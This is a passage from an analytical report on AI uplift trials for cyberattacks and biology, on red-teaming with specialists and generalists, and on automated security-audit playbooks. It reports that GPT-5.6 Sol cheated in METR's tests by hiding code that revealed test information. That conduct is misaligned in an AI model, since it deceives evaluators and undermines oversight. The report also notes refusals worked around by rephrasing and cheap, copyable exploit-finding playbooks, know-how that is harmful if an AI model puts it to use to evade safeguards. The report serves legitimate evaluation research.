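AISI commissioned RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to test whether AI helps people below expert level to carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that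 made up a complete attack.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Across the chains, the differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave novices some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences were not significant either. These speed figures have the same weakness as those from the NeuroGrid contest, because they leave out everyone who failed.

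Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of them needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards on. Someone with a more compliant model, or more practice in explaining a legitimate security exercise, might have gained more.

### How precise is an 18-point gap?

An equal split of 157 people gives about 78 in each group. Suppose that about half of these were novices, so that 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and that 30% of novices complete the easiest chain. Both figures are assumptions, but they give a rough idea of the precision. The 95% margin on the difference between the two groups is

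margin = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.20

or about 20 percentage points. An 18-point gap would have a confidence interval from about −2 to 38 points. The model could have made no difference, or it could have more than doubled the completion rate. The table shows how the margins shrink in larger trials, using the same 30% rate.

| People in each group, per tier | Margin on one tier's uplift | Interval around an 18-point gap | Margin on the difference between two tiers' uplift |
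|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±20 points | −2 to 38 | ±28 points |
| 80 | ±14 points | 4 to 32 | ±20 points |
| 160 | ±10 points | 8 to 28 | ±14 points |
| 320 | ±7 points | 11 to 25 | ±10 points |

The last column matters for any claim that novices gain more than trained users. The gains of 18 and 5 points differ by 13 points, and each estimate has its own error. With 40 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 28 points. Reducing it to 13 points would take about 190 people in each of four groups, nearly five times as many participants as RAND had.

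Aguirre and colleagues describe their evidence of higher uplift among novices as limited. It fits a pattern of "skill-levelling" found in other studies, in which AI helps weaker performers most. Help Net Security reported that in the NeuroGrid contest, too, the AI-assisted teams' advantage in challenges solved narrowed towards the top of the rankings. However, those teams were not assigned at random.

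### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far also produced imprecise results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that modelled stages in producing a virus, with no protocols or human guidance. Seventy-seven could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The developers' safety classifiers were off, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

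Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end of that range, models would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

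The other results are somewhat more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance in a one-sided test for improvement. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger and statistically significant, at 79.7% to 62.5%. But leaving out people who missed sessions can make the groups less comparable, and this result came from one of several comparisons.

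Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps follow one another, so a group that gets ahead early will tend to stay ahead.

The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore range from a modest reduction to more than a doubling, although the estimated probability that AI helps was 85.5%.

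An uplift in the laboratory need not raise the risk of an attack by the same amount. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Much larger gains on paper

Studies in which people only write plans or answer questions have found much more uplift. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two groups of non-experts writing a protocol for recovering a virus, one using AI and the other only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

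Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so odds 4.7 times as high don't mean that people were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, the success rate with AI would be 34%, or 3.4 times as high. If 40% did, the rate with AI would be 76%, less than twice as high. Either would be a large gain, and even the lower end of AISI's interval is a substantial effect.

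Novices also improved greatly in a study of computer-based biology tasks by Scale AI, which supplies data for AI training and testing, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% when they could use several models. The paper reports this as 4.16 times the accuracy, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but here too the figures are odds ratios, not ratios of accuracy.

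The study was only partly randomised. Ten of its 57 participants alternated between working with and without models, while the other 47 did coding and other technical tasks in one condition or the other. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory troubleshooting questions, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts without AI and 5.1% for novices without it. However, experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time.

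The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while the models alone scored 49.2%. The synergy ratio introduced earlier is 0.51 here, so participants missed about half of the score the models could have given them. Novices with models did beat the best model alone on one set of short-answer questions, though some participants had found questions from that set posted online.

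### Why a better plan may not lead to success in the laboratory

A person can copy a good plan from a model without understanding it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues concluded that novices' answers often contained text the model had written. In a laboratory, the person still has to carry out the plan, notice when something looks wrong and decide what to do next.

The dye example shows how a large improvement in planning can lead to only a small difference in final success. Suppose that novices write a workable plan 20% of the time without a model and 60% of the time with one, and that a novice with a workable plan makes the dye 10% of the time. The model then triples the overall success rate, from 2% to 6%. But in a trial with 76 people in each group, researchers would expect only one or two successes without the model and four or five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

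Some of Hong and colleagues' evidence supports this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and video may be better than text for teaching manual techniques. Over the eight weeks, people who had models also became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

Some participants also failed at a step that needed no manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026, analysed the participants' conversations and notebooks. It looked at a decision that participants could make on a computer, before any laboratory work on one of the core tasks. The original trial counted 56 of the 77 participants with models as getting it right. But many had requested incorrect materials along with correct ones, and the notebooks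 showed that only 33 ended up using the correct ones. Only 29 also chose a suitable method.

Twelve people went on to complete the task, a hands-on success rate of 21% among the original 56 but 41% among the 29 who started correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' wrong advice may partly explain the low uplift. The 41% may overstate how often others would succeed with correct advice, since people who made the right choices may also have been more careful at the bench. These counts cover only people with models, so they don't show how much correct advice would have changed the difference between the groups.

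The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, a senior author of the original trial, on the same problem. He said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice would struggle to catch such mistakes.

AISI's own laboratory results are more encouraging for novices. It reports that in internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed, but it doesn't give success rates. The link between use and success may also arise because people who get further into an experiment have more to ask about.

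### Larger studies and newer models

In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights published a much larger planning study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They had 527 non-experts write attack plans in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Participants in the first three domains had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a relevant degree. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model, and nobody carried out any plan.

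One group wrote plans with a pre-release model, another used only ordinary internet search, and a third wrote plans using search, then revised them with the model on a second day. Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Specialists rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the domain. So a model can give expert-level instructions without helping people write much better plans than they would with a search engine.

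The rule for material uplift is demanding, so a model can fail to meet it and still have an effect. Any improvement in the revised plans could have come partly from the extra working time, because nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon changed the model and its safeguards before wider release, and that the changed version no longer exceeded the thresholds.

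Developers also publish trials in system cards, the documents describing a new model and its safety testing. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues, Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. A trial that small can detect a large effect, but the estimate of its size will be very uncertain.

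RAND's hacking challenges provide the clearest sign that results from 2025 have become dated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The trial's participants had been given eight hours. The agents' operators used simple prompts with no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge and stepped in mainly when a process stopped responding.

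Researchers ran the agents and no group of novices took part, so this was not another uplift trial. In at least one case, an agent also built on progress that a different model had already made on the target. Still, it shows how quickly a result can go out of date. The participants in the original trial had used chatbots, and novices with an agent would need to do much less of the work themselves.

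No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer made several of the important mistakes in the 2025 transcripts and handled poor prompts better. This suggests that a repeat trial could find more uplift, although participants would still need manual skill.

### What a null result with novices leaves open

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that each kind of misuse evaluation rests on assumptions about the adversary. If a trial with novices finds no significant uplift, that is some evidence that the models did not make a very large difference to people like the participants, on those tasks and in that time. The result is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with the same models.

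A trained person may gain more or less than a novice, and which it is can depend on whether the gain is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. In the dye example, the model tripled novices' success rate but added only 4 percentage points. Suppose that trained chemists write a workable plan 70% of the time without the model and 85% with it, and carry out a workable plan successfully 60% of the time. Their overall success rate rises from 42% to 51%. The new rate is only 1.2 times the old one, but the gain of 9 percentage points is more than twice the novices' gain.

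Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask better follow-up questions, which may explain why AI sped up trained researchers in other studies. But expertise doesn't guarantee a benefit. In the randomised trial of doctors described earlier, access to GPT-4 raised the median diagnostic score by only 2 points, and RAND's technical participants gained little on the easiest attack chain.

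In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no sign that uplift depended on earlier biology experience, but this doesn't settle the matter either. They could check only the cell-growing task, and all the participants were beginners, so the range of experience was narrow.

### Would training in model use change the result?

All participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues had four hours of training in how to use models before being assigned to groups. The training covered prompting, image tools and ways to deal with false answers, but not the study's own tasks. Since both groups had the same training, the trial can't show how much it helped.

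Some of the participants' behaviour suggests that they still had a lot to learn. About 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image, even though several tasks required them to judge what they were seeing. Hong and colleagues think the trial may have underestimated what more proficient novices could do.

More use of the models did not clearly lead to more success. For the cell-growing task, the estimated link between heavy use and success was positive, but its interval ran from a moderate disadvantage to a large advantage. This is as consistent with no link as with AISI's finding that more active users did better. Neither result would show the effect of training, because heavy users can still write poor prompts.

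A direct test would give every participant a model and randomly assign some of them to longer training. A trial with these two groups would need fewer people than a four-group trial that also varied access to the model. The longer training should teach people how to work with a model without teaching them the subject, because otherwise researchers would not know which kind of knowledge had helped.

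METR (2026) reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. It says future trials will have to answer, among other questions, how novices can learn to elicit new models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* recommends repeating trials regularly because both the models and users' skills are changing.

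## Do specialists find and recognise more than generalists?

In Active Site's laboratory trial, many novices acted on advice that looked plausible but was wrong. A trained biologist might have asked the model a better question or noticed the mistake. Evaluators bring in specialists because some capabilities appear only when someone asks the right question, and some answers are hard to judge without knowing the subject.

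An evaluator can be good at getting strong answers from a model but poor at recognising them, or the reverse. An engineer testing the dye-planning agent might never think to ask how the dye reacts to heat, but he could grade the reply correctly using a chemist's answer key. He might also try hundreds of prompts, get an excellent plan from one of them and record it as a failure because he can't tell that it's better than the rest.

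### Finding a capability

Early red-teaming used both crowds and specialists. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had about 300 crowdworkers make nearly 39,000 attempts to get harmful replies from models. Some workers succeeded far more often than others, so people differ in this skill even when they weren't chosen for their subject knowledge. In 2023 Anthropic described more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity specialists, who found that its models could sometimes give detailed, accurate information at an expert level. OpenAI warned in its 2024 paper on external red-teaming that as models improved, people would need more knowledge to judge the risk of an answer. None of this work compared crowdworkers with specialists on the same task.

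In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes several exercises with specialists. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block dangerous requests. Participants generally used an earlier version without the usual safety training.

| Exercise | People | Time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming in biology and chemistry | Specialists from inside and outside Anthropic, number not given | Not given | The model greatly speeded up and broadened expert research, but was weak at new ideas |
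| Biological scenario trial | Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models | Not given | Teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps |
| Chemical trial | Seven PhD chemists with the model and three with only the internet | Not given | Uplift was mostly moderate |
| Crop-protection exercise | Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in language models | 16 hours | Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

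Without the number of expert red-teamers or the hours they worked, outsiders can't tell how much specialist work went into their findings. Thirty people working for a month might find a weakness that three people missed in an afternoon.

The crop-protection exercise comes closest to a direct comparison. The teams had to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent specialists graded the results on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took the generalists' success as a sign that Mythos 5 had made up for the difference in specialist knowledge.

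With only six teams, luck could easily produce that result. If all the teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). No team worked without the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it. The generalists also had PhDs in biology and a partner skilled at elicitation, so laypeople working alone might have done much worse.

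The exercise measured how well people used a model to solve a problem they had been given, but red-teamers have to work out for themselves what a model can do that might be dangerous. No published study appears to have given specialists and generalists the same model and red-teaming task and compared what each group found.

Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic reports that expertise made a considerable difference. In chemistry, the model's performance rose with the user's scientific knowledge and the amount of elicitation. In Anthropic's broader experience, getting the best scientific work from a model still takes substantial knowledge of both science and language models, and performance drops quickly when a user steers the model badly. Anthropic gives no scores for users at different levels of expertise, so this is a developer's informed impression rather than a measurement.

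These observations don't necessarily conflict with the crop-protection result. A general microbiologist may know enough to guide the model through a plan and rely on it for the details about one fungus. Someone without that general training would have more trouble guiding the model, however much detail it could give about the fungus.

Anthropic used the exercises to judge whether Mythos 5 could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons (the lower threshold), or replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones (the higher threshold). It treats the model as having reached only the lower threshold, but calls the judgement about the higher one much less clear than it was for earlier models. The crop-protection exercise was among the strongest evidence that the model had reached the higher threshold. In a later system card, Anthropic reached the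 same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

### Recognising an answer that would work

The specialists who red-teamed Mythos 5 found errors that a generalist would probably have missed. The model stated quantities with the same confidence whether it had taken them from a source, estimated them or made them up, and the specialists could tell these apart only by recalculating the quantities. When the model went beyond published knowledge, they needed their expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation.

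Nobody checked the specialists' judgements against real-world results. The expert red-teamers in biology graded the feasibility of scenarios they had helped the model produce, and Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before release. A specialist is more likely than a generalist to spot a known flaw, but both could approve a plan that fails for a reason nobody has discovered yet.

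Subject knowledge also helps people interpret a score from a fixed marking scheme. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, while the earlier Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Anthropic compared the answers and found that those from Mythos 5 were shorter and often skipped small steps that earned marks. It concluded that the model had not really become less capable, though someone who saw only the two scores could easily have thought it had.

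### Judging research without an answer key

Research papers are even harder to grade, because no marking scheme can list every good answer in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people who had already worked on a question to judge an agent's attempt at it. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

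The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They solved every technical problem they met except one bug in the scaffold. But the original authors gave the papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data, conclusions that went far beyond the evidence and confusing writing.

A generalist could have noticed some of the faults. Both papers ran over the conference's nine-page limit, for example, which would have led to automatic rejection. It takes more knowledge to see that a paper mostly repeats earlier work, as one reviewer did, or that a few failed experiments don't justify claiming that no solution exists.

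Kirgis and colleagues had specialist and AI reviewers, but no generalists. The agents could ask another copy of the model or three external AI tools to review a draft. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the specialists' criticisms. But they were more lenient than the specialists, usually returning a "weak reject", and mixed the most serious problems with many minor ones. One external tool recommended accepting early drafts. The specialists' main advantage over the agents' own reviews was knowing which faults mattered most.

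Two poor papers can't show how well the AI reviewers judge quality, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. The human graders may have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that other experts could check them. They also published the full record of the run whose question is now public.

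### Teaching an automated judge what experts know

Specialists are too slow to grade thousands of answers, so some developers try to build specialists' standards into an automated judge. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues did this in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) for the sources that AI systems cite when answering questions about the news. Experts developed rules for sorting sources into six types and flagging those under state control. The researchers refined a judge until it applied the rules much as the experts did. For comparison, two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each built a judge from a short description of the task, with no expert labels.

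| Measure | Judge built with experts | Claude Code's own judge | Codex's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the ranking of sources (1 is perfect) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Agreement on which sources are bad (1 is perfect) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Agreement on the ranking of whole answers (1 is perfect) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in scoring whole answers (0–100 scale) | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

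The figures for bad sources use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and an expert agree on 90% of sources but would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or 0.5. Claude Code's judge had a kappa of 0.03, so it agreed with the experts on bad sources hardly more often than it would have by chance.

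The comparison gives an advantage to the judge built with experts. Goldfarb and colleagues counted a source as bad if it fell into certain categories in the experts' rules. The other two judges had never seen those rules and had only one round of revision. The experiment therefore shows that a capable model doesn't arrive at a particular panel's standards unaided, but not that the model's own standards are wrong. The researchers call the comparison preliminary, and several of them work at Forum AI, the company developing the method. Judging news sources is also very different from judging whether a laboratory plan would work.

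Even the judge built with experts agreed only loosely with them on how to rank whole answers. Recognising a bad source is easier than deciding how much several mediocre ones should count against an answer, and the second task is closer to what a red-teamer does when assessing a long, partly correct plan.

### When experts disagree

All of these studies treat expert opinion as the standard, which makes sense only if experts broadly agree. The two experts in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did not. They rated 21 AI-generated research analyses without knowing which model or method had produced each one. Each analysis looked for genetic markers that predict how patients with lung cancer respond to immunotherapy. The study tested whether a package of ready-made research procedures improved the analyses.

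On a seven-point scale, analyses made with the package scored 0.39 points higher on average. But the two experts' ratings of the same analysis differed by an average of 0.67 points, which is larger than that effect. Their intraclass correlation was −0.15. This measure is close to 1 when ratings consistently separate good work from bad and close to 0 when they don't. Small samples can produce negative values, and this one is effectively zero. Reviewers with a biomedical background but no specialist knowledge of the task also agreed poorly on quality, with a correlation of 0.11.

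Low agreement limits how accurate the experts can have been. If two people give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on a plan, at least one of them is wrong. Across many plans,

average accuracy ≤ 1 − (share of plans on which they disagree) / 2

Disagreement among specialists limits how much more accurate they can be, on average, than generalists. If two chemists each judge whether 20 dye plans would work and disagree about 8, their average accuracy can't exceed 80%, even if they are right about the other 12. An engineer who was right 75% of the time would be at most 5 percentage points behind that average. A similar limit applies to ratings on a scale. Under the usual assumption that rating errors are random, the correlation between one expert's ratings and true quality can't exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.25, the limit is 0.5. With a reliability of zero,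 the ratings carry no information about which work is better.

Experienced people often disagree even when they follow an established procedure. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. If each paper had one correct verdict, the committees' average accuracy was at most 87.5%. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

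These results weaken the claim that expert grading is more accurate, but they don't refute it. The analyses in the lung-cancer study may have been too similar for anyone to rank. Most average scores were around 5, and two sensible reviewers who gave every analysis a 5 or a 6 could easily have had an intraclass correlation near zero. The same reviewers might have readily agreed that a much worse analysis was worthless. The two rejected research papers were at the bottom of their scale, where expert verdicts are probably more dependable. However, Kirgis and colleagues report only one set of scores for each paper, so they can't measure agreement.

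Specialists may also notice different things from generalists, even if neither group is consistent. With one model, Kimi K2.6, the package raised the non-specialists' ratings by 1.68 points and left the experts' unchanged. Yao and colleagues suggest that the package may have made the work better organised and easier to read without fixing the faults that concerned experts. That would be a reason for caution about generalist graders, but the evidence comes from three analyses.

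High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since experts with the same training can make the same mistake. An independent test, such as making the dye in a laboratory, can show whether experts or generalists judged the plans better. Evaluators usually can't run that test for hazardous work, but they can use several independent specialists and publish how often they agreed. Anthropic gives no such figure for the graders of its Mythos 5 exercises.

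### Deciding what counts as a success

Some disagreement comes from unclear rules. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI tries to prevent this. Reviewers rate the user's request before they see the model's reply, because a dangerous reply can make an ordinary request look malicious. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. When an agent has built software, cybersecurity experts decide whether the software is dangerous. This is the company's own description of its method, and it doesn't test whether the method works.

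Evaluators sometimes need subject knowledge to apply even clear rules. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had a standard way to score cheating, which it defined as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task didn't allow. In some intermediate submissions, for instance, the model included hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. An evaluator has to understand software well to see that such a submission is not an honest solution.

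After identifying the cheating, METR still had to decide how to treat those runs. The three time horizons mentioned earlier depend on that choice, and they also differ greatly in precision.

| How METR counted the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
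| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the last is equivalent to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

The figures differ so much because they depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator excludes the cheating runs and 70% if cheating counts as success.

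Programming knowledge cannot show which figure is right, because that depends on what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting the runs as failures assumes it would have failed, although it may have cheated on tasks it could solve, and counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions but can still mislead if the model cheats mostly on the tasks it finds hardest. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

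METR trusted none of the three figures, but it concluded from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research tasks.

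## Do stronger models and automated methods reduce the need for skilled people?

In most of the evidence so far, people prompted the model, steered it or graded its work. If models can do more of this themselves, an evaluator's skill might matter less. Some argue that capable agents now plan, choose tools and recover from errors on their own, so almost anyone can get close to a model's best performance by stating a goal. Others argue that people now use their skill to design scaffolds, goals and checks instead of to word prompts, and that this skill still determines the results on the hardest tasks.

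Some hacking results suggest that skill is becoming less important. In Palisade's first contest, an off-the-shelf agent tied with one that had taken 500 hours to build. In the university contest, the best autonomous agent outscored all but one of the human teams.

### Working exploits without security training

Anthropic made a stronger claim in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at the company with no formal security training asked the model to look overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run code on another machine, and that by morning it had produced a complete, working exploit.

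Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried this or how often the model failed. Anthropic's engineers also understand software and probably know how to work with Claude. The account therefore suggests that domain expertise has become less important, but it provides little evidence about people who also lack elicitation skill.

A repeated test gives firmer evidence that the model itself made a difference. Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits.

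The team searched for unknown flaws using a simple scaffold and a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability. But the researchers made choices that a beginner might not. They gave each agent a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. They concentrated on memory errors, partly because software can confirm these automatically and partly because the team had long experience with them.

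They also had a large budget. One search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

Professional contractors check the reports before Anthropic sends them to the people who maintain the software. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. This suggests the model judges severity well, but the reports weren't a random sample, because Anthropic sends contractors the flaws it considers most serious.

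### An agent that writes its own playbook

A weaker model may still need an expert's method. *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could develop such a method itself. The paper's system, EVOHUNT, keeps the model and scaffold fixed and changes only a playbook, a set of text files with instructions for finding and confirming security flaws. EVOHUNT starts with an empty playbook and improves it iteratively.

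1. An audit agent uses the current playbook to examine programs with known flaws, without seeing the answers.
2. An evaluator compares its findings with the published flaws, checks the evidence and reports what went wrong.
3. A reviser uses that report to write a new version of the playbook.
4. The old and new versions both run on the next batch of programs, and the better one becomes the basis for further revision.

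The researchers evolved the playbooks using 813 published flaws from 2023 to 2025, then tested the finished versions on 371 from the first four months of 2026. They evolved one playbook with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and another with GLM-5.1, an open model. For comparison, they tested Codex Security, OpenAI's commercial product for finding flaws.

| System | Playbook | Known flaws found (of 371) | Found with a working exploit |
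|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Empty | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Evolved | 23 | 23 |
| GLM-5.1 | Empty | 36 | 18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Evolved | 42 | 31 |
| Codex Security | Its own workflow | 34 | 13 |

The paper highlights a sixfold increase in working exploits, from 4 to 23. Neither the model nor the scaffold changed, so the original result was clearly due to under-elicitation.

The comparison with the commercial product is limited evidence that the playbook helps. Help Net Security's *A $1,400 experiment in AI security auditing outperformed OpenAI’s Codex Security* emphasised that GLM-5.1 found 11.3% of the flaws, against 9.2% for Codex Security. This 2-point gap has a margin of error of about 4 points if the two systems' results are treated as independent samples, and GLM-5.1 found 9.7% even with an empty playbook. The difference in working exploits, 31 against 13, is less likely to be chance, but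 it can't be credited to the playbook alone because the two systems used different models and software.

Help Net Security points out that a cleaner test would compare an evolved playbook with an expert-written one in the same agent. Ziyue Wang, one of the researchers, told the outlet that this comparison would be hard because many of the best expert workflows are proprietary. EVOHUNT's results therefore show that an agent can do better with an evolved playbook than with no method, but not that it can match a good human method.

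The researchers evolved each playbook only once, so luck may have affected the results. They also relied on an AI judge for the scores. In about 2–7% of cases, the agent found the flaw with an empty playbook but missed it with the evolved one.

The process also depended on human expertise. The researchers wrote the instructions for the three agents, selected the cases and set the scoring rules. The evaluator could recognise a correct finding only because published advisories already described the flaws.

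### Expertise that can be copied

Once an agent has written a good playbook, other models can use it. Wang, Ng and colleagues gave the finished playbooks to two smaller Qwen models, along with short notes adapted to each model. With the GLM-5.1 playbook, the stronger Qwen model found 24 flaws, up from 9, and the weaker one found 17, up from 4. The GPT-5.4 playbook helped less: the models found 19 and 7.

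The researchers suggest that the GLM-5.1 playbook helped more because it spelled out decisions that the GPT-5.4 playbook left to the model's judgement. Written expertise seems to help a weak model most when it is explicit. Even so, neither Qwen model found as many flaws as the 42 that GLM-5.1 found with the same playbook, so some of the stronger model's ability did not transfer.

Once a specialist has written down a method for getting dangerous work from a model, others can easily copy that method. An attacker might get it from someone else and use it without understanding why it works. Evaluators might therefore be wrong to judge a model safe just because only a specialist could find such a method.

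An attacker could also try to create a playbook. Evolving both EVOHUNT playbooks cost about $1,400 in subscriptions over a month, not counting the researchers' work. Running an evolved playbook then cost a median of roughly $2 or less per program. A complete beginner would probably struggle to build the loop that evolves a playbook, but could more easily use a finished one.

Evaluators should therefore consider what written guidance an attacker could obtain, as well as what the attacker already knows. An uplift trial could include a group of novices who receive both a model and a tested playbook. If they did much better than novices with only the model, novices' lack of expertise would offer little protection once such a playbook became available.

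Evaluation teams can also benefit from copied expertise. A small team without a security specialist could start from a proven playbook and spend its time checking the results. It would still need to confirm that the playbook suited the model, because Wang, Ng and colleagues warn that an unannounced model update could make a playbook less effective.

### One model, two scores

Results from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, show how much a few scaffold choices can still matter. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places a model in unfamiliar puzzle games without explaining the rules or goals. The score, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), compares how many actions the model and people need to complete each level. A model scores 100% if it completes every level as efficiently as the human baseline.

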